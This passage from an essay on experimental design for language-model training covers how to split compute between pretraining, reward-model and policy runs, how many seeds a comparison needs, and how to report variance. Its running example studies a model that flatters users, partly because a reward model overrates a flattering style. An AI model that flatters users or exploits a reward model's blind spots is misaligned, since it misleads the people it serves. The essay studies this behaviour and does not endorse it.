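Suppose that for the company with the flattering model, a reward model costs 1 unit, a policy run 10 and a pretraining run 1,000. Suppose also that σ_A is 4 percentage points and σ_B is 3, whether the upstream stage is the reward model or pretraining. For reward models, b* is √(0.1 × 9/16), or about 0.24 policy runs per reward model. The company can't do a fraction of a run, so each policy run should get its own reward model. For pretraining, b* is √(100 × 9/16), or 7.5 policy runs per pretraining run.

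| Design | Cost | True standard error | Apparent standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reward models, one policy run each | 110 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| One reward model, ten policy runs | 101 | 4.11 | 0.95 |
| Three pretraining runs, eight later runs each | 3,240 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| One pretraining run, 224 later runs | 3,240 | 4.0 | 0.20 |

The nine extra reward models add 9% to the cost and cut the standard error by more than half. The estimates above suggest that a reward model may cost only a thousandth as much as a policy run. If so, the advice stays the same, and sharing one reward model saves even less. Starting all 224 runs from one pretrained model is a worse mistake, because the standard error then appears to be a twentieth of its true value.

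The company has usually completed its first pretraining run already, so it has to decide how to use the other 2,240 units. It can do 224 post-training runs, or two more pretraining runs and 24 post-training runs. The second option gives a better estimate of the recipe's average, but reducing the standard error to one point would take about 18,500 units, or 17 pretraining runs with seven or eight post-training runs each.

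The company can use the rule with rough estimates of σ_A and σ_B. In the pretraining example, making half or twice the ideal number of later runs raises the variance by only about 3% for the same budget, but making one later run per pretraining run raises it by 37%.

The rule also works for comparing two treatments that start from the same upstream draws. In that case, σ_δ, which measures how much the treatment's effect varies between upstream draws, replaces σ_A, and b becomes the number of later runs per treatment. If σ_δ is 1 point, the company should make about 30 runs of each treatment before it pays for another pretraining run.

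### When post-training costs more than pretraining

A 100-to-1 ratio of pretraining to post-training compute fits older recipes better than recent ones. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents estimates that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports a similar reversal for a single model, Composer 1.5 from the coding company Cursor, which used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base model.

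The next table shows what such ratios would mean for the design, again with σ_A = 4 and σ_B = 3.

| Pretraining cost ÷ post-training cost | b* | Cost of a full rerun, relative to repeating post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the example above) | 7.5 | 101 times |
| 27 (R1-Zero) | 3.9 | 28 times |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 times |
| 0.13 (7% ÷ 55%) | 0.27 | 1.13 times |

In the last row, keeping the pretrained model fixed saves only about a tenth of the cost of a full rerun and leaves out all of σ_A. A team in that position should redo pretraining every time.

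Few teams are likely to be in that position, because the percentages describe two whole companies rather than the training of one model. The 55% for post-training includes many experiments and failed attempts, often starting from the same base model. If 50 equal post-training runs shared one pretraining run, each would account for 1.1% of the total, compared with 7% for pretraining. The ratio would then be 6.4 and b* about 2. A team should therefore calculate the ratio for the runs it would repeat, using GPU-hours rather than operations, because under Epoch AI's assumptions an operation takes roughly twice as long in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

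### How many seeds a comparison needs

To compare two treatments, a team has to decide how small a difference it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% significance level, each treatment needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same treatment. Verma applies this formula with σ = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and gets 16 seeds per treatment for a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

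The company's σ would also be 5 points if every run had its own reward model, because √(4² + 3²) = 5. Detecting a 5-point effect of a new environment mix would then take 32 runs. But the company can train each reward model once and use it to train one policy on each mix. The reward model's shift then cancels out of the difference between the two policies, and σ falls to 3. Six pairs are enough if the effect is about the same for every reward model. If the company has to estimate σ from the same few runs, it should add one or two pairs.

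The formula can also be solved for the smallest difference a budget can detect, which is about 4σ/√n. With five runs per mix and σ = 3, that is 5.4 points. If a change of 2 points would matter, the company should either find more compute or not run the experiment.

Repeating whole runs quickly becomes impractical at larger scales. Khatri and colleagues repeated their final recipe in three independent runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each and found that the estimated ceiling, the pass rate at which training would level off, varied by about 0.02 either way. They used that margin to judge their other runs, and it was small enough to confirm that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had a real effect, since it raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 under an earlier recipe. But if 0.02 is roughly one standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.02 between two recipes would take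 16 runs of each, or 512,000 GPU-hours in total, which is more than they report for the whole study.

The margin is also uncertain. With three runs and normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could be between half and six times the estimate. The three runs also used an especially stable recipe, whereas some of the alternatives became unstable in longer runs, so results from those alternatives probably vary more.

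### Cheaper ways to gain precision

A team can reduce σ, the standard deviation between seeds, instead of adding runs. Verma found that storing a model's parameters in four bits instead of the usual 16 cut σ to about a third, which lowered the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven. But training in four bits is a different recipe, so results from it may not apply to the 16-bit version. Verma had claimed, from a single seed, that the four-bit version performed as well as the 16-bit one, and later withdrew the claim because it didn't hold up with more seeds.

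More thorough testing reduces σ without changing the recipe. If a policy flatters 30% of the time and the company tests it on 500 conversations, sampling error adds a standard deviation of about 2 points. With σ_B = 3, this raises the number of runs needed by nearly half. With 5,000 conversations, the increase is only 5%. Under the allocation rule, if a policy run costs as much as 100,000 test conversations, the best number of conversations per run is about 4,800. Verma reports that one checkpoint answered 66.7% of trivia questions correctly on a test of about 36 questions, but 55.6% on a test of 500.

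Shorter runs may also save compute. Khatri and colleagues describe how the pass rate R rises with compute C by the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^s).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. With s = 2, close to the value for the paper's final recipe, training reaches 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. A curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the next 8,000. A team that trusts such predictions could use the same compute for twice as many runs, each half as long.

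The whole training curve matters because an early lead may not last. In those experiments, small batches did better early in training, but larger ones overtook them. Flattery may follow a different curve. It could stay rare for most of a run and then spread quickly once the policy finds a style that the reward model overrates. The company should train at least a few policies to full length before relying on short runs.

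### Borrowing a variance from smaller models

The allocation rule requires a value for σ_A, and later runs from a single upstream draw cannot provide one, no matter how many there are. Comparing a company's successive models may not help either. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so a habit common to all of them could come from one pretraining run.

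Even three pretraining runs give only a rough estimate. If the company knew σ_A and σ_B, the 95% confidence interval for its three-run design would be ±4.7 points. If it has to estimate the variation from the three averages, the interval widens to about ±10 points.

One way around this is to pretrain smaller models. If each small run takes a hundredth of the compute of a large run, 20 of them take a fifth of the large run's compute. With 20 runs, the true standard deviation is likely to be between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate, if noise from later stages is small. It is harder to tell whether the large model varies as much as the small ones.

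Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models with the same 25 combinations of seeds at each of three sizes, which allows a modest test. The table gives the standard deviation of held-out accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging summaries | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Judging assistant replies | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Judging whether summaries are faithful | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

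Using the smallest models to estimate the standard deviation for the largest would have given about the right value for assistant replies, less than half the true value for summaries, and nearly twice the true value for faithfulness. The spread doesn't change consistently with size, so a team can't simply apply a correction.

Borrowing just the ratio of σ_A to σ_B from smaller models isn't safe either, even if the company measures σ_B on its own model, which requires only more post-training. In the best-of-n results from the same reward models, pretraining seeds mattered more relative to fine-tuning seeds at the smaller sizes than at the largest, so the borrowed ratio would have overestimated σ_A by roughly 25% to 65%. Rare failures may also not appear in small models, as happened in the smaller *PolyPythias* runs.

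A borrowed σ_A is therefore good enough for planning the number of later runs but not for reporting a standard error. If it is wrong by a factor of 2.7, the company will choose the wrong number of later runs, but the variance of its estimate will be only about 7% above the minimum for the same budget. If the company uses the same value to calculate a standard error for results from one pretrained model, the standard error will be wrong by nearly the same factor. The company should show how its conclusion changes when σ_A is half or three times the borrowed value.

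### When a full rerun is worth buying

If the company only wants to know why its current model flatters users, it shouldn't pay for another pretraining run. Every policy it might release in the next few months will start from the company's existing pretrained model, so variation between pretraining runs doesn't affect the decision. A full rerun is relevant to claims about the recipe, such as that training on thumbs-up ratings produces flattering models in general.

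Even then, one extra pretraining run is a crude test. With eight post-training runs from each of two pretrained models, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so a gap of 10 points would be unremarkable. The extra run could reveal a change worth knowing about, such as flattery falling from 30% to 5%, but it couldn't estimate the recipe's average precisely.

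A compute budget is often better used on smaller models. With the 16,000 GPU-hours of one reinforcement-learning run, a team could pretrain about 14 one-billion-parameter models and check whether the behaviour appears in all of them. This works only if models of that size show the behaviour at all. If they don't, and post-training takes up most of the large model's training compute, full reruns of the large model may be the better choice.

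Safety researchers have to fit such experiments into a small share of a company's resources. Safety work used an estimated 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At that rate, a full rerun that took 3% of a year's research compute would use half of the year's safety allocation. The researchers would need a strong reason to think that the answer to their question depends on pretraining, and could first look for one by testing public models that were pretrained with several different seeds.

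### What to report

Readers can judge a result only if they know which random choices the runs shared. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) sets a good example by testing each model four times and labeling the spread as variation between tests, not between independent reinforcement-learning runs. On a 2024 mathematics competition, two of its models averaged 54.2% and 50.8%, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 8.0 points between test rounds. Testing noise alone gives the 3.4-point difference a standard error of about 5 points, and retraining the models would add more uncertainty.

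A report should also list every run, including failed and abandoned ones. With σ = 5, the best of ten runs will on average score 7.7 points above the recipe's true mean, and a reader who sees only that run can't correct for the difference.

The team should choose its main measure before it sees the results. Verma compared four ways of stabilising training. One called COMBO had the best validation accuracy at step 40 but ranked fourth on highest training reward within 100 steps. The team should also report its test settings. One model that Verma trained scored 16.7 points above its starting point when it answered directly and 23.6 points below when it reasoned first. Verma also found that a changed software library was the reason nobody could reproduce one result, and therefore recommends recording the model version, the software versions and a fingerprint of the test script for every run.

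The claim should match what the runs varied.

| What the runs varied | What stayed fixed | What the company can claim about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Data order in post-training | Pretrained model, reward model | Its average rate with this pretrained model and this reward model |
| Seeds of the reward model and the policy | Pretrained models, ratings | Its average rate with reward models trained on these ratings |
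| Environment mix, with several seeds per mix | Reference policy, reward model | Whether these mixes change it, starting from this policy |
| Every random choice, including pretraining | The recipe | Its average rate under this recipe |

For the design with ten reward models, the company might write that it trained ten policies, each with its own reward model fitted to the same ratings, and that they flattered users in 30% of test conversations on average (95% confidence interval 26.4% to 33.6%). It would add that all ten started from one pretrained model, that an eleventh run crashed before producing a policy, and that the interval doesn't account for variation between pretraining runs or groups of raters.
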